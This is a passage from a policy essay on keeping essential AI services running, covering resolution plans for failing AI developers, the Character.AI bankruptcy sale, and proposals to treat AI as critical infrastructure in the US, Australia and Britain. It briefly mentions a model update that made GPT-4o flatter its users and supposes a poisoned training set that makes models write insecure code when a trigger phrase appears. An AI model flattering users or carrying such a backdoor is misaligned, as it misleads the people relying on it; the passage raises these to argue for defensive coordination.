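Regulators also question how much detail is useful. A separate FDIC rule requires plans for the insured bank rather than its parent. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed cutting the information required under that rule by more than half, and S&P Global reports the agency's complaint that existing plans had become long narratives. Roland (2026), in *US FDIC proposes easing of bank resolution plan requirements*, adds that the proposal would raise the rule's asset threshold from $50 billion to $100 billion. An official taking over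 a bank at short notice probably needs a list of contracts and telephone numbers more than a discussion of strategy.

### The plan that Switzerland did not use

Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, had a resolution plan when it came close to failing in March 2023. Customers had withdrawn more than 110 billion francs in the last three months of 2022 alone. Under the plan, the Swiss regulator would have wiped out the bank's shareholders and turned a large amount of its debt into new shares, giving the bank enough capital to keep operating.

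On Sunday 19 March, the Swiss government instead announced that UBS, the country's largest bank, would take over Credit Suisse for about 3 billion francs. The state promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses on certain assets, and backed part of the central bank's emergency lending. In August of that year, UBS gave up the loss guarantee without having used it.

Two American banks had failed earlier in the month, and Swiss ministers feared that applying the plan to such a large international bank would set off a wider crisis. They had a weekend to decide, and they had a willing buyer. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries, later concluded that the plan had been a workable alternative. It may have been, but nobody had used such a plan on a bank that size.

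Ministers would probably make the same choice if a large AI developer were failing and a rival offered to buy it. A quick sale could keep the service running, but it would also remove an independent supplier, as the Swiss sale did. A hospital that used one company's model and kept the other's as a backup would then depend on a single owner for both models. A plan for an AI developer should therefore describe how to avoid a rushed sale and set conditions for one.

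### How Bulb's customers kept their electricity

Bulb Energy sold gas and electricity to 1.5 million customers in Great Britain. Wholesale energy prices rose sharply in 2021, and 29 suppliers failed between July 2021 and May 2022. The energy regulator, Ofgem, usually moves a failed company's customers to another supplier within days. Bulb was the largest to fail, and Ofgem decided that Bulb's customers needed a different kind of protection.

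On 24 November 2021 the High Court put Bulb into special administration, a procedure that Parliament had created ten years earlier but nobody had yet used. The court appointed three administrators from Teneo, an insolvency firm. Ordinary administrators work mainly for creditors, but these had a statutory duty to maintain customers' supply at the lowest practicable cost until they could rescue or transfer the business. The government lent them money, up to an initial limit of £1.7 billion. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023) found that Bulb maintained normal service throughout.

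Finding a buyer was harder. Advisers on the sale contacted 77 companies and investors, but by June 2022 only Octopus Energy was still bidding. Octopus paid £113 million for Bulb's customers, and the transfer took effect on 20 December 2022, 13 months after the failure. The government supplied another £1.22 billion to make the transfer possible and agreed to pay for the customers' energy until the end of March. Three rival suppliers challenged the deal in court and lost, according to Mills & Reeve's *Court upholds sale of Bulb to Octopus Energy*.

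The National Audit Office put the gross cost at £3.02 billion, or about £2,000 per customer. Octopus made its final repayment in September 2024. The profit in the title of Octopus Energy's *UK Government reaps £1.5bn profit from Octopus-Bulb deal, closing the bailout chapter* (2024) excludes the administration's cost, which was a similar sum. *Octopus Energy to Repay £3bn Taxpayer Support for Bulb Rescue* counts both and gives an estimated shortfall of about £6.1 million, or roughly £4 per customer. Utility Week reports that the final figure depended on matters the administrators still had to settle in 2025.

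That result was due in good part to luck. The government told the administrators to buy most energy a day ahead instead of fixing prices earlier, although Ofgem had advised fixing at least some of them. Teneo estimated that this saved £240.7 million by December 2022, but a further rise in prices could have made the approach very expensive. In November 2022 official forecasters expected the rescue to cost £6.5 billion.

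Bulb was also an unusually easy business to keep running. It was a retailer, so the same power stations and cables would have served its customers whichever company billed them. The administrators needed cash, a billing system and enough staff to answer customers' calls. An AI developer's administrators would also need a working model, the chips to run it and engineers who understood both.

### Character.AI's 21 million accounts

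Character.AI let people create chatbots with distinct personalities and talk to those made by other users. It filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026, while facing lawsuits and investigations over harm to children. Few people would call the service critical infrastructure, but its case shows what happens when an AI company goes bankrupt and no law requires anyone to protect its users.

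The company kept the service open while it looked for buyers, because a working platform is worth more than a closed one. It also offered buyers the private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. Some users had told "therapist" bots about self-harm and eating disorders. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the sale would also include internet addresses, location data and the risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged.

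In early November, 40 state attorneys general set nine conditions for handling Character.AI's user data. Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) found that the draft contract met none of them. The first offer for the platform was $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before Character.AI selected it. Character.AI asked the court to keep the buyer's financial backer secret. Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) reports that under that deal, chats would move to the buyer without users' further consent, and the seller's privacy promises would end when the sale closed.

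The attorneys general of 41 states and Washington, D.C. objected. They argued that Character.AI had promised never to sell users' data, that state law barred the sale of minors' chats and other sensitive conversations, and that the contract did not limit how the buyer could use or resell them. They also argued that the platform could not lawfully be transferred without the safeguards that state chatbot laws require.

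Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December, but with a much higher bid. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at more than $32 million, of which $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The buyer plans to keep the service running. Existing users' chats will move with it, but the accounts of users under 18 and their associated data will not. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, with completion expected at the end of the month.

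The states' pressure probably helped keep minors' accounts out of the sale. The states' other objections seem only partly resolved. A 19-year-old's account may contain chats from when its owner was 15, and the announcement does not explain what will happen to those chats or to the records left behind. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) wanted the court to delay the sale until it knew how the company had built its models. If the models were trained on children's conversations, removing the children's accounts would not remove what the models had learned from them.

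A hospital whose AI supplier went bankrupt could face the same dispute over patients' records. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* warns that a bankruptcy sale may not override privacy law. The hospital would be much better off if its contract required the supplier to delete the hospital's data regularly, because an administrator cannot sell deleted records.

### What a resolution plan for a foundation model would contain

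The plan would begin with a list of the essential services that use the model, because an administrator might not be able to afford to keep it running for everyone. Free chatbot users would lose access first, as they would in a capacity shortage.

Somebody outside the company would need to hold a current copy of the model's weights, along with the software, instructions and safety filters that make up the service. The copy could be encrypted, with two institutions each holding part of the key so that neither could open it alone. The custodian should test the copy at least once a year by starting the service from it. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its released models for at least the company's lifetime, but *Proof of Retention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that nobody outside can check this. The promise could also lapse in a bankruptcy, just when customers needed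 the copy.

The copy of the model is useless without chips that can run it. The developer could sign a small, separate computing contract for essential users, which an administrator could take over at a fixed price. If that capacity were part of one huge contract, the administrator might have to either pay for far more chips than those users need or lose access to all of them. The contract should cover hardware the model already runs on, since changing chips can alter its answers.

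The administrator would also need perhaps a few dozen engineering, security and customer support staff. Rivals would try to hire them as soon as the bad news came out. Octopus says 94% of Bulb's employees chose to stay when it offered them jobs, but AI engineers have many more alternatives. The plan should name the roles, provide for a trained deputy in each and put retention pay where other creditors cannot reach it.

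A sale puts security at risk, because strangers are inspecting the company and unhappy employees are leaving. Bidders could test the model through its ordinary interface, with the buyer receiving the weights only after the sale closed. A government should know who is paying for a model that can break into computer systems, even if a secret backer might be tolerable for a chat app. The buyer should also have to keep the safety filters running. Otherwise, a model that its developer had restricted to approved organisations could become available to anyone who paid.

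Finally, the administrator would tell the organisations that depend on the model which version they would get and how long the service could continue. That period has to match the money available, because a promise of 90 days' notice is of little use if the company has only enough cash to run for ten days.

### The bills an administrator would inherit

Anthropic's securities filing for the third quarter of 2026 shows revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) links the loss to expensive short-term computing contracts. A loss of about 3% of revenue doesn't suggest that a growing company is about to fail.

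Anthropic's long-term commitments are much larger, with purchases and leases worth $895.4 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes another $150 to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. About a quarter of the $895.4 billion is subject to conditions or cancellation rights, and some payments run to 2045, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The company can presumably meet these payments if revenue keeps growing quickly, but it will still owe most of them if growth stalls.

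An administrator would not have to pay the whole sum. American bankruptcy law lets a company reject contracts it no longer wants, leaving the supplier with a claim for damages that may never be paid in full. But the companies that had borrowed money to build data centres for Anthropic could then fail too. Other AI developers may rent from the same companies, so one developer's bankruptcy could disrupt a financially sound rival.

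Keeping only the essential services running would cost far less. Anthropic's revenue and operating loss imply operating costs of about $190 million a day, including research and training. If an administrator could stop the research, cut off most users and serve the rest for 5% of that, it would need about $9.5 million a day, or roughly $860 million for 90 days, before counting those customers' payments. The 5% is a guess, and a real plan would have to measure it. Still, a developer of this size could set aside $860 million, while no government could easily take on $895 billion of contracts.

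### Whether planning invites a bailout

Critics would say that such a plan shows that the government considers the developer too important to fail. Lenders might then charge the developer less than its risks justify, and data-centre builders might accept its promises too readily. As with the designation of bank suppliers, customers might become less careful and smaller rivals might lose business. These are reasonable worries about a company that has promised to spend 13 times its annual revenue.

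Lenders can already see that hospitals and banks use these models, and may expect a rescue whether or not anyone writes a plan. If a developer ran out of cash and ministers had no custodian, no reserved chips and no list of essential users, they could keep the hospitals' service running only by paying all the company's bills, which would also rescue its shareholders and lenders. With a plan, ministers could let the company fail and keep a small part of its service running. Congress required banks to write such plans, known as living wills, partly to avoid taxpayer bailouts.

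Bulb supports this reply, though not completely. The government spent billions, but it had a legal way to protect the customers without rescuing the owners, and it recovered nearly all the money. Credit Suisse is harder to reconcile with the reply, because it had a plan and the state still took on risk while shareholders received 3 billion francs. Having a plan does little to convince lenders that they will lose money if ministers are afraid to use it.

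The case for planning seems stronger overall, provided the plan settles who pays. Developers should fund the reserve in proportion to the essential work their models do. Any public money should be spent only on the essential services, as a loan that the administrator repays before other creditors' claims. Regulators should rehearse the plan with the ministers who would have to approve it, including how they would respond if a rival offered to buy the whole company by Monday morning.

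## The proposal to make AI a critical infrastructure sector in the United States

On 20 August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called on the president to make AI the country's 17th critical infrastructure sector. The existing 16 include energy, water, communications and financial services. Designation would give one federal agency the job of knowing how the AI industry could fail, but little power to make the industry prepare.

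### What designation does

The president can create a sector by naming it in a memorandum and giving it a lead agency. For example, the Department of Energy leads for energy and the Treasury for financial services. The lead agency assesses the sector's risks, passes on information about threats and helps companies respond to incidents.

Companies in a sector usually form a coordinating council, which meets with a corresponding council of government officials. A federal framework let these councils meet confidentially until the Trump administration abolished it in 2025. Experts and infrastructure operators objected, and in July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed a replacement called ANCHOR-CI, according to *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026). Confidentiality matters because a developer is unlikely to describe an unrepaired weakness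 if attackers or competitors might read the minutes.

Companies in a designated sector mainly gain government help. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* lists incident response, security software, federal monitoring tools and tailored threat intelligence, often free of charge. Designation also influences which companies agencies help first when they cannot help everyone.

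A national security memorandum of April 2024 added a way to set priorities within sectors. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA in the Driver’s Seat Over Critical Infrastructure* describes a non-public list of "systemically important entities", which helps the government decide where to focus. For AI, the list might include a developer whose model runs in hundreds of hospitals and leave out a start-up with a popular chatbot. The memorandum also called for minimum security requirements and, according to WaterISAC, which shares security information among water companies, reflected a view that voluntary measures have limits. But a memorandum can only direct agencies to use the powers they already have, and cannot itself impose fines on companies.

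ARI's proposal relies on the memorandum's lists and plans, but the memorandum's future is uncertain. Crowell & Moring's *Changes to Critical Infrastructure Requirements* warned that the memorandum's requirements might not survive the second Trump administration, and in March 2025 the president ordered a review of it. It appears to remain in force. CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* presents it as the replacement for the 2013 directive that set out the 16 sectors.

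The main binding duty comes from a separate law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Once CISA's final rule takes effect, the act will require companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA published a draft rule in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and moved its target to May 2026. The draft would have covered about 316,000 organisations.

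ARI presents this reporting duty as one of the benefits of designation. Designation may add less than ARI suggests, because the draft rule covers most companies above a certain size in any existing sector, and large AI developers probably already belong to the information technology sector. The law also concerns harm done to systems "without lawful authority". A break-in at a developer would qualify, but a developer's own bad update, such as the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, probably would not.

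### ARI's case under CISA's four criteria

ARI defines the sector as the organisations, facilities, technologies and industries whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy and operate AI systems. It divides the sector into model development, computing facilities, chip design and manufacture, and the platforms that deliver models to customers. The sector also includes infrastructure built specially for AI, such as a data centre's own power station.

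CISA proposed four criteria for new sectors in 2021, after Congress asked it to review the list. The first requires a sector's assets or systems to provide a common function. ARI's definition makes this criterion unnecessarily hard to meet. A chip factory and a company that sells a model to hospitals both contribute to AI, but they fail in different ways, and chip factories already belong to existing sectors. A sector limited to model developers and the companies that host their models would be more coherent.

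The second criterion is that disruption would do debilitating harm. Much of ARI's evidence concerns how often people use AI. In a 2024 Ernst & Young survey, 64% of federal employees said they used it daily or several times a week, but that doesn't show whether their offices could manage without it. The military evidence is stronger. In 2026 the Pentagon made Palantir's Maven Smart System a "program of record", a step towards building it into military command throughout the armed forces. Losing such a system during a war could be debilitating. But the Pentagon, unlike a small hospital, can require backups in its contracts, so this evidence is better support for AI's importance than for a new civilian sector.

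ARI has a strong case on the third criterion, which is whether existing rules leave the sector's risks poorly managed. None of the frontier AI laws requires a developer to keep its service running for those who depend on it, and no federal agency is responsible for checking what would happen if the service stopped.

ARI also makes a good case on the fourth criterion, that the sector would benefit from coordination. Suppose three developers train models on the same public collection of documents, and one discovers that an attacker has planted text in it that makes a model write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. The models otherwise behave normally, so the other two developers might not notice for months. A council with agreed contacts and legal protection for shared information could warn them the same day. Without a council, the first developer's security team would have to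 decide whether to warn its rivals, and its lawyers might object.

### Attacks on data centres

ARI's most concrete evidence of a threat is Iran's attack on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. Iranian state media described the targets as "the enemy's technological infrastructure". CyberScoop reports that Iran used drones in the attack, and that Ukrainian drones disrupted internet services when they struck Wildberries, a Russian online retailer.

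These strikes leave little doubt that governments will attack data centres in wartime. They are weaker evidence about harm to people who rely on AI, because neither ARI nor CyberScoop identifies an AI service that failed or an essential function that stopped as a result, and Wildberries is a retailer. An AI provider that loses one site can sometimes serve its customers from another, if it has spare chips there and the law allows the data to move. Designating AI a critical infrastructure sector in the United States would not have given DHS authority over buildings in the Emirates, although it might have brought Amazon earlier warnings.

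Attackers can disrupt a data centre by hitting the power and network infrastructure it depends on. ARI notes that large transformers can take months or years to replace, while most AI data centres have only short-term backup power. Their internet traffic passes through a small number of exchange points, and power lines and fibre cables often follow the same route, so one storm or construction accident could cut both. A hospital with two AI suppliers has no practical way to find out whether both depend on the same substation. A lead agency could collect this information from all the companies and identify shared dependencies, which may be the most useful thing designation could add.

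Some of ARI's other examples are less relevant to continuity. Tiny losses of data on a network can stall the training of a new model, but a hospital needs the current model to keep working. ARI also mentions a Chinese university that used advanced chips through Amazon's cloud, which is a problem for export controls but did not interrupt service for Amazon's other customers.

### Why Washington refused space and the bioeconomy

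CISA had also proposed evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy, the part of the economy based on biological products and research. In 2023 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank, argued for making space systems a critical infrastructure sector. It cited attacks on satellites, other sectors' dependence on them, their unusual technical features and the amount of American ground equipment abroad.

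The 2024 memorandum kept the list at 16 sectors. Senior officials said a separate space sector did not make sense because space was already so embedded in "many different sectors." They considered the bioeconomy's risks too similar to those of existing sectors to warrant a new one.

ARI replies that AI differs on both counts. Space already had regulators, including the FCC for satellite communications, whereas no agency has comparable authority over AI. AI also has unusual weaknesses. For example, attackers can poison its training data or steal model weights, and one compromised model can affect everything built on it.

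The reply to the bioeconomy precedent is convincing. The reply on space only partly addresses the officials' stated reason, that space was spread across many sectors, which is also true of AI. A better answer is that electricity, communications and information technology also serve every other sector, yet each has a sector of its own, so wide use alone cannot disqualify AI. It matters more whether the suppliers share problems they could usefully work on together, and the few companies that train and host foundation models clearly do.

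### Regulating uses instead of the industry

The main alternative is for each existing sector to set its own rules for AI. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the lead agencies to assess the risks of using AI in their sectors. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the approach doesn't depend on it.

The main advantage of leaving AI to existing sector regulators is that they understand what a failure would do. A health regulator knows that a wrong drug dose is more urgent than a badly worded appointment letter, and can require hospitals to keep a pharmacist's check on doses but not on letters. Electricity regulators already have binding standards and auditors. A general AI agency would have to start from scratch, and might write one rule that suited neither hospitals nor power stations. Sector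 rules also apply to the organisation that decides whether to rely on the model.

Separate sector regulators can miss a shared risk when many sectors use the same model. The health regulator could require every hospital to name a backup, and the banking regulator could require the same of banks, but unless someone compared the lists, neither might notice that the hospitals and banks had all named the same supplier.

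A second alternative focuses on a small number of critical systems, whatever their sector. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, objects in *Critical Risks*, written in early 2024, that the existing sectors are far too broad to support regulation. The chemical sector includes perfume, bookbinding and car paint, and the commercial facilities sector includes casinos and about 2.1 million office buildings and shops. According to CISA documents, the chemical, commercial and healthcare sectors together make up more than half of the American economy. The figures may overlap, but a law for "AI in critical infrastructure" could still cover a perfume factory's scheduling software.

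Mercatus attributes this breadth to the policy's original purpose, which was to help companies and officials share information after the attacks of September 2001. Including too many companies does little harm if they only receive warnings, but much more once a law attaches duties to the same list, because companies cannot tell whether they must comply and officials cannot tell which companies matter most. Mercatus wants Congress to define a much shorter list of systems whose loss the country could not withstand, with limits that an agency could not gradually expand.

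This is a strong argument against basing binding duties on an AI sector as broad as ARI's, but a weaker one against a sector that only provides support, since Mercatus sees some logic in broad coverage for sharing information. The two approaches could be combined, with every AI company receiving threat warnings and Congress requiring continuity plans only from those that support a defined set of essential services.

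The shorter list would need regular revision. Mercatus reasonably wrote in 2024 that water, power and pipeline systems made little use of AI. A list drawn up then might have included a power station but left out the AI model it would later rely on. Congress could write a test into the statute, such as how many people would lose an essential service within a day, and require an agency to apply it every year, so that each revision wouldn't need a new law.

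In a December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton and colleagues focus on the organisations adopting AI. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle to control. They expect AI to replace staff, leaving fewer people able to step in or reverse a decision. They therefore urge governments and companies to apply established resilience practices now, before the systems become too expensive to change.

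A water company about to install an AI control system could keep its manual valves for perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars. Five years later, it may have removed the valves, sold the spare parts and lost the last employee who knew how to use them. A federal agency created then could warn the company about threats, but the company would still have no way to run the plant without AI. Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector does not directly affect such choices, but a sector regulator could require the company to keep the valves as a condition of installing the system.

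Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official who co-wrote the Carnegie paper, told CyberScoop that he still expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to receive a designation eventually. In *From Code to Concrete*, he also calls for mapping and stress-testing the infrastructure behind AI. He doubts whether a 17th sector would accomplish much if it just copied the other 16, which he described as "all over the place" in how they work.

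### Who would lead, and with what staff

ARI wants CISA to lead the AI sector. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, told CyberScoop that CISA already manages eight sectors and has experience with problems that cross departmental boundaries.

Other departments may disagree, and Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, predicted a turf war because Commerce and the Treasury have had larger roles in AI policy under Trump. He had seen the attempt to create a space sector struggle because every agency had to accept the same leader. Commerce would bring closer knowledge of the models because it oversees the government's AI testing centre. It also controls exports, and in June 2026 it used that authority to force a model's withdrawal. A developer might hesitate to tell Commerce about a weakness if the department could respond by taking the developer's model away from every customer.

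CISA lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that the agency never replaced its chief AI officer, who left that year, and was not among the first agencies to get access to Claude Mythos Preview. An industry source told Axios that the cuts, and doubts about the agency's future, had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat information with.

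A designation without new money could make this worse. The AI sector would compete for the analysts who now help water companies and hospitals, and much of the analysts' time might go to the companies that need it least. Anthropic and OpenAI, unlike a rural water company, can afford large security teams. Congress could limit the problem by funding the AI work separately or by charging the largest developers for it.

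CISA has also been moving away from the sector system. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, argued in March 2026 that relationships should matter more than formal designations in deciding which agency leads, according to CyberScoop's *CISA official advises agencies not to get too hung up*. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that Andersen wants to concentrate on "crown jewels", the systems whose disruption would do the most damage. This focus is closer to Mercatus's idea than to ARI's.

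The government can already work with AI companies without creating an AI sector. In February, CyberScoop reported on CISA's plans for an AI information-sharing centre. Hayden said that under ANCHOR-CI, CISA's director can quickly call meetings about new threats and add individual companies to existing sectors. Adding the main developers to the information technology sector might bring most of the practical support within weeks and avoid much of the argument over who leads, but it would not create a federal office dedicated solely to studying AI dependence.

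### What officials have done since September

In September 2026, Andersen told reporters that CISA needed "people that can pivot from day to day", as Geller (2026) reported in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*. Generalists can move quickly between emergencies, but they are less likely to know which hospital systems use which AI model, and that knowledge takes years to build.

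Later that month, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross described plans to use AI to defend critical infrastructure and urged chief executives to monitor the AI agents working in it, according to *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026). The advice about agents is sensible, but if utilities come to depend on AI to detect intruders, a model outage could leave them exposed while attackers know about it.

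The White House also set up a task force to protect Americans from AI's cyber risks. CISA was not involved, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). In November the agency was still missing from public discussion of the task force, and experts warned in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

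CISA meanwhile concentrated on rebuilding. In October it began a year-long review of its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). In November it gave staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). Late that month, the White House announced a coordinated programme that includes modernising federal systems (The White House, 2026, *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure*).

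Most of this activity treats AI as a tool for defending infrastructure or as a threat to it. ARI is asking the government to protect AI as infrastructure in its own right. That would require someone to ask developers and their customers what happens when a model stops working.

### Australia attaches duties to a secret list

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act covers 11 sectors. They include data storage and processing, and space technology, which the US government refused to make a critical infrastructure sector, but not AI. Operators must report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours, and many must also maintain a risk management programme.

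Since 2022, the responsible minister has been able to declare an especially important asset a "system of national significance". The minister considers how much its loss would harm the economy, society, defence or security, and how far other critical assets depend on it. An AI regulator would need to measure something very similar to this dependence. By 2023, ministers had declared more than 160 such systems.

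Declaration doesn't impose any new duties automatically. The head of the Home Affairs department can choose from four, according to what the system needs:

- **Planning:** the operator writes a cyber incident response plan and keeps it up to date.
- **Exercises:** the operator rehearses its response to an incident and reports on how well it went.
- **Vulnerability assessments:** the operator examines the system for weaknesses, or officials do so if it cannot.
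- **System data:** the operator sends information about how the system is running. If it can't produce the reports, the department may require it to install software that sends the data.

This solves part of Mercatus's problem, since membership in the broad sector brings only modest duties and the demanding ones are reserved for a short list. The government can also ask for an exercise without imposing the other duties. For example, an AI developer might have to rehearse with several hospitals how it would respond to an intruder who had altered a model's instructions.

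The list of systems is secret. That makes it less useful to attackers, but an Australian hospital cannot find out whether its supplier has had to hold an exercise or how the exercise went. The hospital might therefore pay for its own checks on a supplier that officials have already examined thoroughly, or trust one that nobody has examined.

The regime would also leave out much of the AI that Australians use. A hosted model might count as data processing, but the law covers only assets in Australia. If a Sydney hospital's requests went to a data centre in Oregon, the minister could probably not declare the system that processed them critical infrastructure. The law's duties also concern cyber attacks and similar interference, so they offer little protection against a developer's own mistakes.

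### Britain's unfinished bill

In September 2024 Britain made data centres part of its critical national infrastructure. The government promised their operators help from a dedicated team of officials and better access to security agencies, but the designation placed no duties on them in return. The government then had to seek new legislation to impose any.

That legislation, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, entered Parliament in November 2025 and was still under consideration in October 2026, when the government proposed adding the power to inspect foreign AI companies. As introduced, the bill would regulate larger data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. They would have to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. They would also have to tell customers who were likely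 to suffer harm, which American sector designation does not require. The most serious breaches could bring fines of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Regulators could also designate a "critical supplier" to an essential service if an incident at the supplier could seriously disrupt the economy or daily life. This resembles the critical third party regime in finance, but would extend to hospitals, transport, energy and water. A foundation model developer could qualify, but the bill as introduced covers only companies that supply the essential service directly. If a hospital bought a scheduling tool from a software company, it might depend completely on the model inside the tool, yet the regulator could designate only the software company. Parliament could close this gap by including indirect suppliers that an essential service cannot run without.

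| | United States, if AI became a sector | Australia's systems of national significance | Britain's bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The president | A minister | Parliament sets the categories; regulators name critical suppliers |
| What receives the status | A whole industry | A particular asset | Types of company, plus named suppliers |
| Main support | Threat information, free services, priority for help | Closer work with government security staff | Guidance from regulators and security agencies |
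| Main duties | Cyber incident reports, once a final rule applies | Any of the four duties that the department selects | Security measures, incident reports and, for some companies, warnings to customers |

The differences would become clear if an intruder altered a model that 60 hospitals used to check prescriptions, so that it stopped warning doctors about a dangerous combination of drugs. Under the draft rule, an American developer would report the attack to CISA within three days, and the hospitals would find out if CISA or the developer warned them. An Australian developer might already have practised for such an attack. In Britain, a data centre company would have to warn affected customers itself if the intruder had broken into its systems.

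If the developer had made the same change by accident, the American and Australian reporting duties probably would not apply. The British bill might still require a report, because the rules it builds on cover both accidental and deliberate harm to a system's security. The 60 hospitals would need the warning just as urgently, since they would have to recheck the same prescriptions.
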